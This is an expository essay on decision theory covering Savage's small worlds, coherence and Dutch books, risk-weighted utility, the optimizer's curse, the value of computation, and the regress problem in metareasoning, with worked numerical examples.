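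His optimism seems misplaced outside lotteries. People buy insurance because money is worth more to them after a fire than before it, so inferring a householder's beliefs from what she will pay for cover overstates how likely she thinks a fire is. *Nonlinear Utility Models Arising from Unmodelled Small World Intercorrelations* (*Management Science*, 1992) concludes more generally that Savage's axioms justify maximising expected utility when the model includes every uncertainty, but don't by themselves justify it in a small world, which leaves some out.

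### Whether small worlds are found or made

Savage writes as though Jones already had preferences in the grand world, and the small world only had to match them. The statistician Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, rejects this picture. People often violate Savage's postulates, and most theorists had thought this irrelevant because the postulates concern how people should choose. Shafer argues that the case for the postulates relies on assumptions that experiments have refuted. He thinks people construct their probabilities and preferences, as well as the small worlds in which they make these judgements. He treats an expected-utility analysis as an argument by analogy, which compares the person's problem with that of a gambler in a pure game of chance. The analogy is not always convincing, and another kind of argument is sometimes better.

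Savage's book suggests a reply. He uses his postulates to check his own decisions. When he notices that he prefers f to g, g to h and h to f, he feels as uncomfortable as when he catches himself in a contradiction, and he finds it easy to reverse one of the three preferences. A person can use a standard of consistency this way while still making up her mind. Experiments that show people violating the standard then undermine it no more than people's mistakes in arithmetic undermine arithmetic.

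Binmore goes further and reads Savage as describing how people construct their preferences. On this reading, a person begins with gut feelings, asks what she would believe after each possible course of events, finds that her answers conflict, and adjusts them until they don't. Savage did something similar himself. When the economist Maurice Allais showed him in Paris that his answers to a pair of choices violated his own axioms, Savage changed the answers. If Binmore is right, Savage and Shafer both think people construct their preferences, but they disagree about how much the resulting preferences are worth.

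Coherence also gives less guidance during construction than it may seem to. The sailor valued a seaworthy boat at 200, but her refinements averaged 170. She can restore coherence by lowering the 200, by raising the value of a year with enough money from 220 back to 260, or by deciding that her money is more likely to last. All three repairs satisfy the equation equally well, but she goes to sea under only two of them. She has to decide which of her judgements to trust. She might reasonably trust the detailed ones more because she thought harder about them, but that is a further judgement about her own thinking.

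Binmore concludes that the theory applies only in small worlds, where a person can complete the adjustments. He compares Savage's axioms with Euclid's, which work well for a triangle in a field and badly for one drawn across the surface of the earth. He says that Savage called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply the theory outside small worlds, but Savage used those words only about taking "look before you leap" to extremes. Savage goes on to judge small worlds by whether they reproduce the grand decision in miniature, so he still uses the grand world as a test, whereas Binmore places it outside the theory.

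*Making decisions in large worlds* defines a small world as one where it is always feasible to look before leaping. By that definition the omelette is a small-world problem and the sailing year isn't, but the definition is hard to apply while making a decision. The sailor who has listed "seaworthy" and "not seaworthy" has considered everything she knows to consider, and she doesn't discover that her world was larger until she thinks of the money.

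### Renting the Alfa Romeo

Loui works through such a reversal with the Alfa he wanted to rent in San Francisco. He puts the chance that his department will reimburse him at 0.4. Counting the expense and the pleasure of driving the Alfa, he values renting it at 10 if the department pays and −1 if it doesn't. He values renting an economy car at 2. Then he realizes that the department's chairman may be displeased, and he values the outcomes again.

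| What Loui takes into account | Department pays (0.4) | Department doesn't pay (0.6) | Alfa | Economy car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| expense, driving the Alfa | 10 | −1 | 3.4 | 2 |
| the same, and the chairman's reaction | 8 | −4 | 0.8 | 2 |

He should rent the Alfa according to the first row and the economy car according to the second. Loui says such a reversal is impossible on Savage's view but "a fact of life" on his own. This is slightly unfair to Savage, who worried that a small world might mislead, but Savage's definition does rule out a small-world utility that omits the chairman.

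Whether Loui has been incoherent depends on what the numbers mean. He may have learned something. Suppose he first thought the chairman equally likely to be displeased or delighted, and that the two outcomes would be worth 8 and −4 with a displeased chairman but 12 and 2 with a delighted one. The original figures of 10 and −1 were then correct averages. Renting the Alfa would be worth 0.4 × 12 + 0.6 × 2 = 6 with a delighted chairman and 0.8 with a displeased one, an average of 3.4. When Loui remembers that the chairman would be displeased, he coherently lowers the value from 3.4 to 0.8 because he has new information.

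Loui's story is slightly different, because in it he considers only the chairman's dissatisfaction. If thinking about the chairman could only lower the value of the Alfa, then 10 was too high from the start, and a coherent person would already have lowered it. A reversal counts as learning only when the person couldn't have predicted which way her estimate would move, because otherwise her earlier estimate was wrong by her own standards.

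A defender of Loui can say that 10 was meant to reflect only the expense and the driving, and that Loui labels it that way. He states that a value based on an incomplete list of properties need not be related to the probabilities of the properties left out, so he is deliberately rejecting the coherence assumption for this kind of value.

But the running total is then a poor basis for choosing unless the omissions roughly balance. Comparing 3.4 with 2 makes sense if what Loui has left out is about as good or bad for one car as for the other. The chairman's reaction matters only because it counts against the Alfa but not the economy car. Anyone who acts on a partial value is guessing that the rest won't change the ranking, whether or not they assign that guess a probability.

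### Describing an outcome and finding out about it

A coherent agent's choice can't change merely because she describes the outcomes in more detail. This follows from the equation, as long as the refinements don't also depend on the act. But analysing the outcomes can change her choice, even if her values are right on average.

Suppose a woman can take a sure 5 or choose an act that she values at 4. She knows the act is equally likely to be worth 0 or 8, and that an hour's analysis would reveal which. If she replaces "4" with "0 or 8" in her table, the average is still 4, so she still takes the 5. If she does the analysis, half the time she will find that the act is worth 8 and choose it, and otherwise she will take the 5. On average she gets 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.5 with the analysis and 5 without it, so the hour is worth up to 1.5 to her, even though her values obeyed the coherence assumption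 all along.

The coherence assumption therefore gives her no reason to stop at the rough description. It guarantees that 4 is the right number to use if she has to choose now. It doesn't guarantee that every refinement would lead to the same choice, so people are mistaken when they treat it as showing that further analysis is pointless.

In Savage's theory the two claims are nearly the same. His ideal person can learn by breaking an egg into a saucer, but she can't learn by thinking, because she has already drawn every conclusion that follows from what she knows. Without new evidence, her analysis can only redescribe. Real people redescribe and draw new conclusions at the same time. When Loui adds the chairman to his list, he distinguishes more possibilities and also works out, from things he already knew, which of them is likely.

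### Selling the parts back

A betting argument like the one against incoherent probabilities applies to the values of outcomes. In both, an incoherent person accepts a *Dutch book*, a set of trades on which she is sure to lose. Suppose a unit of utility is worth a dollar and the outcome is driving the Alfa at the department's expense. A customer values the drive at $10 when she doesn't think about the chairman. When she does, she thinks he is equally likely to be annoyed, which would make the drive worth $6, or calm, which would make it worth $10, so its average value is $8. A dealer sells her a voucher for the drive for $10. He then pays her 0.5 × $6 = $3 for her right to use it if the chairman is annoyed, and 0.5 × $10 = $5 for her right to use it if he is calm. She now has no voucher and $2 less than she started with.

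The argument assumes that she will trade at exactly the prices she thinks fair, and that two rights together are worth the sum of their separate prices. Skyrms notes in *Coherence* that a bookmaker who knows his customers may do well to post odds far from his real beliefs, and may even profit from incoherent odds. He also quotes Frank Ramsey, who gave the argument in the 1920s but objected mainly that an incoherent person's choice would depend on the form in which somebody offered her the options. The sure loss is a sign of this fault, which she would have even if she never met a dealer. *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory* also defends the argument as worth more than most of its critics think, without claiming that it compels everybody.

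Loui accepts that his view leaves deliberators open to Dutch books, but he considers them harmless. A person might commit herself to one act when more thought would have led her to choose another, and the two acts together would guarantee a loss. But, as the philosopher Henry Kyburg had argued in 1978, nobody who has committed herself to the first act would go on to take the second.

This reply works against a dealer who presents both trades together, because the customer can see that she would pay $10 and get back $8, and she will refuse. It works less well when the trades come one after the other. If she buys the voucher for $10 and then thinks of the chairman, she will believe it is worth $8, and selling it for $8 would be sensible. She loses $2, but so does somebody who buys shares at $10 and sells them at $8 after reading bad news. She lost the money because she didn't know something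 earlier, which doesn't by itself show that she was irrational.

Lowering a valuation after further thought is harder to excuse if it keeps happening. Suppose that whenever a woman rents a car, she ignores what other people will think at first and remembers it later. A dealer who has noticed this habit can sell her the rental in the morning and buy it back for $2 less in the afternoon, each time she rents. She can protect herself without knowing whose opinion she will remember, because she only has to notice that her second valuation is usually lower than her first and reduce her first offers accordingly. The betting argument therefore counts against changing one's mind after analysis only when one could have foreseen the direction of the change.

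### A rule that depends on the level of detail

Coherence is hard to achieve, but replacing expected-utility theory can make the problem worse. *Risk writ large* (Thoma and Weisberg 2017) shows this for a rival theory that the philosopher Lara Buchak proposed in 2013. Buchak wanted to allow for people who dislike risk more than expected-utility theory permits. Her *risk-weighted expected utility* starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each increase in utility from one outcome to the next better one, multiplied by r(p), where p is the chance of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. Her usual example of a cautious agent has r(p) = p².

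Take a gamble with equal chances of 0, 1 and 2. The chance of getting at least 1 is 2/3 and the chance of getting 2 is 1/3, so the cautious agent values the gamble at

0 + (2/3)² × 1 + (1/3)² × 1 = 5/9.

Now lump the two lower results together. Given that one of them occurs, each has a chance of 1/2, so by the same rule the lump is worth (1/2)² × 1 = 1/4. The gamble becomes a 2/3 chance of 1/4 and a 1/3 chance of 2, with a value of

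1/4 + (1/3)² × 7/4 = 4/9.

Suppose the agent can have a sure 1/2 instead of the gamble. She should gamble if she distinguishes three results and refuse if she distinguishes two, although she knows the same things in both cases. Under expected-utility theory, the gamble is worth 1 either way, because the combined result is worth 1/2 and 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 2 = 1.

Buchak accepts this consequence and says people should apply her theory only to final outcomes, described in all the detail they care about. Thoma and Weisberg argue that this undermines the example that made the theory attractive, the pair of choices Allais put to Savage. Most people prefer a sure $1 million (A) to a gamble with a 0.89 chance of $1 million, a 0.10 chance of $5 million and a 0.01 chance of nothing (B). Many of them also prefer a 0.10 chance of $5 million (C) to a 0.11 chance of $1 million (D). No assignment of utilities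 makes both preferences maximise expected utility. Buchak's rule allows both if nothing has utility 0, $1 million has utility 1 and $5 million has utility 2, since A then scores 1 and B scores 0.9901, while C scores 0.02 and D scores 0.0121.

But someone who is sure to get $1 million still faces an uncertain life. She may fall ill, lose a lawsuit or marry happily. Thoma and Weisberg therefore replace each prize with a bell-shaped spread of possible lives, centred on the prize's old utility, with a standard deviation of 0.2. This spread is narrow, since the million is worth five standard deviations. The sure million (A) now scores about 0.887 and the gamble (B) about 0.900, so the cautious agent takes the gamble and the common preference disappears. They tried other powers of p between 1 and 10 and found none that restored the pattern at this spread. Halving the standard deviation to 0.1 restores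 it for powers from 2.05 to almost 2.9. But the agent would then have to be almost certain that bad luck would never lower her utility by as much as a million dollars would raise it. They acknowledge that other versions of the theory may do better.

The agent might instead decide for herself where to stop. The philosopher Edward McClennen held that wherever she sets her horizon, she has to ignore any further detail about the outcomes there. Buchak's agent could then value the million simply as a sum of money. Thoma and Weisberg answer that the further detail matters to the same person in other choices, such as how to invest the money, so her values would have to change from one problem to the next. They add that someone who accepts Buchak's theory but can't describe everything would do better to use ordinary expected utility in small worlds, because the two theories give mostly the same results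 in the grand world.

If the value given to a roughly described outcome is the correct average of the values of the finer outcomes it covers, leaving out the detail does not distort the calculation. Few rival theories share this advantage. Critics object that someone has to find these averages without doing the analysis they summarise.

### Whether people's values are averages

A defender might hope that people's judgements automatically account for whatever they haven't mentioned. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested a similar idea by showing people a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start, with branches such as the battery, the fuel system and the ignition, and a last branch for all other problems. They asked how many of every hundred failures belonged under each branch. Another group saw the same diagram with three branches missing.

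People who saw the full diagram put about 8 of every 100 failures under "all other problems", and about 47 under that branch and the three missing ones combined. The second group, whose diagram lacked those three branches, should therefore have put about 47 under "all other problems", but they put 14. Car mechanics were also insensitive to what was missing. People also judged a branch more important when it was shown as two.

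This experiment concerned probabilities, which affect the value of an unrefined outcome through the term Pr(r | o). A 1993 study by Eric Johnson and three colleagues found a similar effect on prices when it asked people what they would pay for life insurance on a flight. The average offer was about $14 for cover against terrorism and about $12 for cover against death from any cause. The second policy pays whenever the first does, so it can't be worth less. Learning is a poor explanation of the difference. The word "terrorism" may have reminded people of a danger they had overlooked, but in that case the people who priced the wider policy had left that danger out, and $12 was too low. The questions were hypothetical and the figures are averages, so they don't show that anybody would pay more for the narrower policy if offered both together.

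Binmore reports that in experiments on choice under uncertainty, expected-utility theory does fairly well only when the experimenters both use a simple setting and select their subjects. One team, for example, excluded people who gave different answers to questions that differed only in wording. The people who remain may well have coherent values, but the selection makes them a poor guide to everyone else.

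### Why the favourite disappoints

Values can also change predictably when the estimate of each act is unbiased. Suppose three acts are equally good, and a woman estimates the value of each. Each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low, and the errors are independent. She chooses the act that looks best. Her estimate for that act is too low only if all three estimates are, which happens one time in eight. It is therefore too high by 7/8 − 1/8 = 0.75 on average.

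If the errors follow a standard normal distribution instead, she overestimates the best-looking of three equally good acts by an average of 3/(2√π), or about 0.85 standard deviations. The figure is 0.56 with two acts and 1.54 with ten, so the overestimate grows as she compares more acts. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. An act tends to rank first partly because it is good and partly because the person has overestimated it, and closer analysis tends to correct the overestimate. Loui examined the Alfa again because it had ranked first, so his disappointment with it is what one would expect.

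The woman's estimates are right on average in one sense, but not in the sense the coherence assumption requires. For an act whose true value is fixed, her errors cancel out on average. The coherence assumption concerns the average true value of all the acts she would estimate at 12. If the true values of acts of this kind have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, and her errors also have a standard deviation of 1, that average is 11, not 12. She should therefore move every estimate halfway towards 10. The act she chooses will then be as good as she expects, on average, however many acts she compares.

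So an agent who meets the coherence assumption doesn't suffer from the optimizer's curse. To meet it, she has to know how much acts of this kind differ and how large her own errors tend to be. An investor with records of a hundred past forecasts can estimate both. Aethelred, who would retire only once, had no such records, but his planner could tell him how other people's retirements had turned out.

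## Treating computation as an act with a cost

The woman choosing between a sure 5 and an act she valued at 4 stood to gain 1.5 from an hour's analysis, so she should do the analysis only if the hour costs her less than that. Expected-utility theory can handle this decision without changing its formula if she adds to her list the act of computing something first and then choosing.

The statistician I. J. Good distinguished *type I* rationality, which means reasoning as the axioms require however much computation that takes, from *type II* rationality, which takes the cost of computation into account. Offered a dollar to name a distant digit of π, a type I agent would spend a year computing it if necessary, while a type II agent would guess. Like Hacking, Good let an agent's probabilities change when she thinks, even if she observes nothing new.

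Horvitz (1987), in *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints*, applied Good's idea to programs that advise doctors. The time needed for exact probabilistic reasoning can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, and a patient may not be able to wait. Horvitz concluded that even a committed Bayesian should sometimes prefer a rough method to an exact one.

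### The value of a computation

Suppose an agent is considering a computation c, which might give any of several results r. Write P(r) for her present probability that c will give r, and EU(a | r) for the expected utility that act a will have for her once she knows r. The *value of the computation* is the expected gain from choosing after it instead of before it, less its cost:

V(c) = Σ P(r) × maxₐ EU(a | r) − maxₐ EU(a) − cost(c), summed over the possible results r.

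Here maxₐ stands for the highest expected utility among the available acts. By 1961 Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer were using this kind of calculation to decide whether an experiment was worth its price. In the new use, the experiment is a computation the agent does in her head or on her computer.

Savage's bet on a remote digit of π is a simple example. If the prize is 1 and the agent guesses now, every digit has a 0.1 chance of being right, so her best act is worth 0.1. If she computes the digit first, she will name the right one, so her best act will be worth 1. The value of the computation is therefore 1 − 0.1 − cost, and she should compute only if the cost is less than 0.9. If her program gives a wrong digit one time in twenty, the limit falls to 0.85. If somebody also offers her a sure 0.6 to give up the bet, the reliable computation is worth only 0.4 before costs, because without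 it she would take the 0.6 instead of guessing.

Horvitz splits the value of using a program into the value of the act it leads to and the cost of arriving at that act. For a physician, this cost might include the delay and the difficulty of understanding the program's reasons for its recommendation. He complained that computer scientists mostly studied how long a program takes to finish, as though an unfinished answer were worthless. A half-sorted file or a rough diagnosis can still be useful. The figures below are invented, and assume that each minute of delay reduces the value to the patient by 0.8.

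| Minutes of computing | Value of the treatment chosen | Cost of delay | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 10 | 80 | 8 | 72 |
| 20 | 90 | 16 | 74 |
| 30 | 95 | 24 | 71 |

The doctor should stop the program after 20 minutes, although its advice is still improving.

### What the agent must already know

To use the formula, the agent needs a probability for each possible result of the computation before she does it. She can get these from symmetry for the digit of π, and from records in some other cases. For example, a chess program can count how often a deeper search has changed its choice of move, and by how much. But the governor who offered a bounty for cobras had no record of how often another hour's thought had exposed a flaw in such a scheme.

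The formula also needs her present values to be right on average. For every act a,

EU(a) = Σ P(r) × EU(a | r).

This is the coherence assumption applied to the results of a computation instead of to refinements. When it holds, a free computation never has a negative value, because the agent can ignore the result and act as she would have without it. When it fails, an agent who follows the formula may turn down a free computation. Suppose a woman values an act at 4, could take a sure 3 instead, and expects that analysis would lower the 4 to 2 because she is usually too optimistic. After the analysis she would take the 3. The formula subtracts the 4 she expects now from that 3, which gives the analysis a value of −1 even if it is free. She should instead lower the 4 to 2 immediately and take the 3 without any analysis.

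Real programs often do well without meeting this condition. Icard reports that learned estimates of the value of computations routinely violate it. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald used such estimates to control a program that played the board game Othello, and its search was thirteen times as efficient as the standard method. The estimates only had to be good enough to direct the search towards useful computations.

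### One step at a time

*The Control of Reasoning in Resource-Bounded Agents* (Schut and Wooldridge, 2002) describes Russell and Wefald's method for deciding whether to keep computing or to act. At every moment the agent has a default act, the one it would perform if it had to stop thinking. It estimates the value of each available computation, which is the expected improvement on the default act minus the cost of the time it takes. It performs the computation with the highest value, updates its estimates and repeats. When no computation has a positive value, it performs the default act.

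The exact value of a computation depends on everything the agent might compute later, which could go on without limit. Russell and Wefald therefore made two simplifications. Their program compares only single steps of computation, choosing the one with the highest immediate benefit, and it values each step as if the program would act right afterwards.

These simplifications can make an agent stop too soon. Suppose one of two acts is worth 1 and the other 0, and each run of a program returns the better act with probability 0.8, independently of other runs. The first run returns A. If a second run also returns A, she will choose A. If it returns B, the evidence is balanced and she may as well still choose A. A second run can't improve her choice, so its value as a single step is zero minus its cost, and she stops.

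But she could plan to run the program again and, if the two runs disagree, use a third to decide. That raises her chance of being right from 0.8 to 0.896. The second run disagrees with the first 32% of the time, so she needs 1.32 more runs on average. The plan is worth carrying out if each run costs less than 0.096/1.32, or about 0.073. She has to look two steps ahead to see this.

*Learning to select computations* (2017) treats the whole sequence of computations as one problem. The states are the agent's beliefs. Each computation changes those beliefs and incurs a penalty, and the agent receives an outside reward only when it stops and acts. In one of the paper's examples, the agent must choose which cities to evacuate before a tornado, and it can keep refining its estimate of the danger to each. Looking further ahead avoids the mistake above, but the agent must then solve a larger problem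 before it can choose even one computation.

In the problems that paper studies, every computation has the same cost. *Cognitive Friction* (2026), which concerns software agents that send queries to outside tools, lets the cost change while the agent deliberates. A query costs more when the network is congested, and the cost of delay builds up. These changes can reverse the decision about further runs. If the second run costs 0.05 and the third would cost 0.10, the plan costs 0.05 + 0.32 × 0.10 = 0.082 on average, which is less than the gain of 0.096. If congestion raises the cost of the third run to 0.15, the plan costs 0.098 on average and the agent should stop. The agent now has to predict future costs as well as future results.

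### Choosing a machine

Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, have the agent choose a whole procedure at once. The procedure is a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer program. It receives an input t, such as a number to test, and produces an act. The expected utility of a machine M is

EU(M) = Σ Pr(s, t) × u(s, t, M(s, t), C(M, s, t)), summed over states s and inputs t.

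M(s, t) is the act that machine M produces, and C(M, s, t) is the machine's *complexity*, which can stand for its running time, memory use, size or even how hard it is to discover. The agent's utility u depends on both. Since she may be unsure what a machine will do or how long it will take, both can vary with the state s. Some of these states are mathematically impossible, as under Hacking's axioms, because an agent who hasn't tested a number needs one state where it is prime and another where it is composite.

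Their main example is a test for prime numbers. The agent wins $1,000 if she says correctly whether a number is prime, loses $1,000 if she is wrong, and gets $1 if she passes. Suppose the number is odd and just below 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion), and she thinks it equally likely to be prime or composite. She has no computer, and each division takes her a minute, which she values at 50 cents. One kind of machine divides the number by the smallest odd primes in turn, answers "composite" if one divides it exactly, and otherwise answers "prime".

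| Machine | Expected prize | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess at once | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Pass | $1 | $0 | $1 |
| Try 10 primes | about $750 | up to $5 | about $745 or more |
| Try 100 primes | about $885 | up to $50 | about $835 or more |
| Try every prime up to 2²⁰ | $1,000 | over $20,000 on average | a loss of over $19,000 |

Ten divisions are enough to identify about three-quarters of the odd composite numbers of this size, so she is right seven times in eight, and her expected prize is 7/8 × $1,000 − 1/8 × $1,000 = $750. To be certain that a number is prime, she would have to try 82,024 divisors, which would take 57 days without sleep. Savage's theory would require the correct answer, but the best of these machines makes 100 divisions and sometimes gives the wrong answer.

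Halpern and Pass can also put a value on help with a computation. A secret number between 1 and 1,000, worth $1 million to the agent, is locked in a safe whose combination has 40 binary digits. Somebody offers to sell her the first 20 digits. Knowing them would make it practical to open the safe, because at one combination per second, the time needed to try every possibility would fall from about 35,000 years (2⁴⁰ combinations) to 12 days (2²⁰). Yet in the usual sense the information seems worthless, since it doesn't change her probabilities for the secret number.

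The model also fits some familiar human behaviour. Older Harvard professors who already had a health plan took up a new option much less often than new professors did. Someone fairly happy with her plan already knows what it is like, and may reasonably decide that studying the others isn't worth the effort. A new professor has no existing plan to keep. This explanation is plausible, but the difference in enrolment doesn't prove it, since older professors might also have had different medical needs or simply disliked change.

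A machine's complexity can include the difficulty of discovering it, but in the model the agent can compare all her machines and their costs at no cost.

### Deciding how much to think

*Metareasoning* is reasoning about which reasoning to do and when to stop. Icard shows how it can be worthwhile with an example adapted from Hacking. A scientist must tell the authorities whether the roads will be icy, and thinks the chances are even. Reporting ice is worth 15 if she is right and −20 if she is wrong. Reporting no ice is worth 10 if she is right and −25 if she is wrong. If she reports at once, she should report ice, which has an expected value of −2.5.

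She can also run a rough simulation, which costs 2.5 and is right three times in four. If it predicts ice, reporting ice is worth 6.25, and if it doesn't, reporting no ice is worth 1.25. The average is 3.75, or 1.25 after paying for the simulation. An exact calculation also costs 2.5 and is right nine times in ten, but it has a 0.6 chance of never finishing, which brings its net value down to −0.4. Finally, she can spend 1 to find out whether the exact calculation would finish, and then run it if it would and the simulation if it wouldn't. This is worth

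0.4 × (9 − 2.5) + 0.6 × 1.25 − 1 = 2.35,

where 9 is the average value of reporting after an exact calculation that finishes. So she does best to compute which computation to make. (Icard gives a lower value for the simulation because of a slip in arithmetic, but the preliminary check comes out best in his version too.)

Icard also tested metareasoning in a computer simulation. He generated random decision problems with utilities from 0 to 100, in a small world of five linked variables. An agent could sample possible states of the world at random, according to its probabilities, and then chose the act that did best across its samples. More samples gave it better information, but each one reduced its utility by an amount that varied from problem to problem and averaged 1.5.

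Seven of the agents each drew a fixed number of samples. An eighth first checked the cost per sample, then drew one sample if the cost was above 2.5, two if it was between 1.5 and 2.5, and so on, up to 15 if it was below 0.5. Icard charged this agent the cost of one extra sample for this step. The averages are over 100,000 runs.

| Agent | Average utility |
|---|---|
| always 1 sample | 65.6 |
| always 2 | 67.4 |
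| always 3 | 67.4 |
| always 4 | 66.8 |
| always 5 | 65.9 |
| always 7 | 63.5 |
| always 9 | 61.1 |
| sets the number by the price | 68.5 |

The lead of 1.1 may be partly an accident of how Icard set the prices. He drew them from bell-shaped distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean somewhere between 0 and 3, and he doesn't mention excluding negative prices. If he kept them, about 13% of the problems paid agents to draw samples. The eighth agent drew 15 samples in those problems, so the payments alone would have put it about 1.2 ahead of an agent that always drew two, which is its whole lead. It averaged 70.6 when Icard didn't charge for the extra step, and without the payments it would still have been about 2 ahead. (The charge should have cost it about 1.5 on average but lowered its score by 2.1, which is another reason not to rely on the exact margins.)

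The simulation shows at most that a rule for deciding how much to think can take so little computation that its benefit exceeds its cost. Icard offers it as a proof of concept. He gave the agent both the rule and the cost of computation, so the agent didn't have to discover one or estimate the other, and the rule works only for choosing a number of samples. A program that Michail Lagoudakis and two colleagues wrote in 2001 supports the same modest conclusion. It chose among three methods of sorting a list based on the list's length, and it was faster than any of the three methods alone.

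### The regress

In 1954, Savage considered treating calculation as an act and thought it would certainly be more realistic. But he suspected that any formal attempt would lead to "fruitless and endless regression". The philosopher Gilbert Ryle had raised a similar difficulty five years earlier. If acting intelligently requires thinking first, and thinking can itself be done more or less intelligently, then one must first think about how to think, and so on.

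Suppose an agent may perform an act only after working out that it has the highest expected utility. Computations are acts, so she must also work out which computation to perform. That takes a further computation, which she must choose in the same way, and so on. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) makes the same point about policies. If the agent subtracts from each policy's utility the cost of evaluating it, finding the policy with the best net utility has a cost of its own, which she should subtract as well.

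Each choice has to wait for the choice above it, and there is no highest level at which to begin. This is a problem even if the higher levels take little computation. If each level takes a tenth as much as the one below, for example, infinitely many levels together take only 1.11 times as much as the lowest, but there is still no level at which to begin.

Reasoning at the higher levels can also take a lot of computation. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* proves hardness results for three problems of this kind, including how to divide thinking time among several tasks when the answer to each improves with time. An agent who insisted on finding the best division could use up all the time she had for the tasks before she found it.

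Icard points out that a conflict arises even without infinitely many levels. A driver speeding towards a fork in the road should pick a branch without deliberating, and a theory that counts the cost of thinking implies this. But consulting the theory is itself deliberating, so a driver who consults it has already violated it. He concludes that people can use the theory to make some decisions but not all of them.

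### Stopping at some level

Hacking replied to Savage that the regress is harmless. A scientist may spend ten minutes with a pencil deciding how to program a computer that will then run for hours. She can ignore the cost of the ten minutes, because practical estimates are never accurate to better than one or two per cent. In general, an agent can allow for the cost of thinking at as many levels as she likes, as long as she ignores it at the highest level.

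This works when each level costs much less than the one below. It is less convincing for a chess player with one minute left for a move, who might use half of it deciding which lines to examine. Icard agrees with Hacking about the scientist but asks how an agent can know in general that the cost is small enough to ignore.

His own suggestion is a monitor that runs automatically and settles only whether to think or to act. If the result is to think, the agent may deliberate about anything, including how to deliberate, and then the monitor runs again, so she can deliberate at as many levels as she finds useful. This avoids the regress because the monitor works like a reflex, responding to a few simple cues such as the importance of the problem and the time available. The speeding driver's monitor sends her straight to choosing a road, without her having to decide not to deliberate.

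This is a believable account of how people avoid endless deliberation, but Lin (2014) asks what would make it *rational* to stop at some finite level. A reflex can end the regress and still lead to disaster, as happened if the governor's monitor made him act as soon as a plan looked likely to kill snakes. Neither Hacking nor Icard explains how the agent comes to have a good rule at the top level.

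### Lipman's fixed point

The regress is also a problem for the economist who is trying to describe the agent. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, observes that it seems inconsistent to say that people choose their acts imperfectly because thinking is costly, and then to assume that they choose their decision procedures perfectly. The same inconsistency arises if the economist instead assumes that people choose perfectly at a higher level, such as when they decide how to choose a procedure.

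In his example, an agent can take $100 or choose a second option that pays nothing if a given 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. She doesn't know whether the number is prime, so her options also include ways of finding out, such as using a calculator. But she may be unsure whether her calculator can handle 500 digits, so her options include ways of settling that, such as buying a book of algorithms, and she may be unsure about the book too.

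Lipman describes this as an operation on sets of options. The operation takes a set and returns all the procedures the agent could use to reduce her uncertainty about the options in it, including acting without further thought. Applying it again to the new set gives the next level. He asks whether this ever produces a *fixed point*, a set that the operation leaves unchanged. Such a set would already contain every way of learning more about its own members, so there would be no higher level to add.

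He proves that a fixed point always exists. Repeating the operation once for each whole number may not be enough to reach it, because the agent can have further doubts about the options those steps produce. But the construction can continue past all the finite steps, in a transfinite sequence, and it eventually reaches a fixed point. The modeller goes through this sequence to make sure that the description of the agent's options is complete, so the agent doesn't have to go through it herself.

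Lipman then assumes that she chooses the option she perceives as best. He thinks there is no alternative to this assumption, because only whim could explain her choosing any other option. The assumption removes the inconsistency that worried him. He models any difficulty she has in comparing her options as uncertainty about them, and includes the ways of reducing that uncertainty in the model.

But the model now explains her choice entirely by her perceptions. Lipman calls these a "primitive, gut-level view" of her situation and doesn't explain where they come from. Almost any choice is the best one according to some set of perceptions, so the model predicts little until somebody specifies hers. It also gives her no method for deciding. If she wants to know whether to buy the book, she learns only that she will buy it if buying it seems best to her, all things considered.

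### Settling the procedure in advance

If someone has already chosen an agent's decision procedure, she doesn't have to choose one when she makes a decision. Horvitz used the term *bounded optimality* for making the best use of computation, given assumptions about the problems an agent will meet and the resources it will have. Russell and his colleagues later defined it as a property of programs. A program is bounded optimal if no other program that could run on the same machine would do better in the same environment. The program may include some metareasoning, but only if the metareasoning improves its results enough to justify the computation it uses.

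This changes when it is worthwhile to reason about how to reason. Suppose the computation needed to find a rule lowers utility by 1,000, and the rule raises the utility of each decision by 2. An agent that looked for the rule during a single decision would lose 998 overall. A designer who finds the rule once and builds it into the agent will break even after 500 decisions. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* compares this with a change in moral philosophy, when some writers began to judge general rules, rather than individual acts, by their consequences. The paper also notes that bounded optimality coincides with Good's type II rationality if a designer builds the agent for one decision in one situation.

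The model leaves out the designer's thinking. She has to decide which programs to consider and how long to compare them, so she faces the same regress as anyone else. She must also know what problems the agent will meet. If the governor's training had prepared him for ordinary pests, it would have been optimal only for rats that nobody could profitably breed. People have no designer, and their habits of thought come from evolution, upbringing and practice. Nothing guarantees that these habits are the best available.

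Horvitz warned that bounded optimality may not be well defined, because the best way to control an agent's reasoning may depend on reasoning at an arbitrarily high level. He added that finding and confirming the optimum while a decision is pending could take more effort than it is worth. He expected designers to rely on partial analyses made beforehand, or to settle for the best of a few known strategies.

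### Giving up the optimum at the top

The remaining possibility, and the conclusion Mongin draws from the regress, is to let the highest-level choice be less than optimal. Herbert Simon's followers had long argued that a rational agent needn't optimise. *Does optimization imply rationality* (Mongin 2000) defends the stronger claim that an optimising agent needn't be rational, which even theorists of bounded rationality had generally denied. It uses a simple model of a firm, adapted from a more abstract analysis in *Infinite Regressions in the Optimizing Theory of Decision* (Mongin and Walliser 1988). Mongin thinks the weakness of optimising is that its internal costs can be out of proportion to what it achieves for the firm's original objective.

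For example, suppose a firm's usual level of output earns it 97 a year, and the best possible level would earn 100. Finding the best level costs 5, so a firm that optimises its output ends up with 95. A cleverer firm first spends 1 to work out whether optimising is worth the cost. It finds that it isn't, keeps its usual output and ends up with 96. A firm that keeps its usual output without doing either calculation earns 97.

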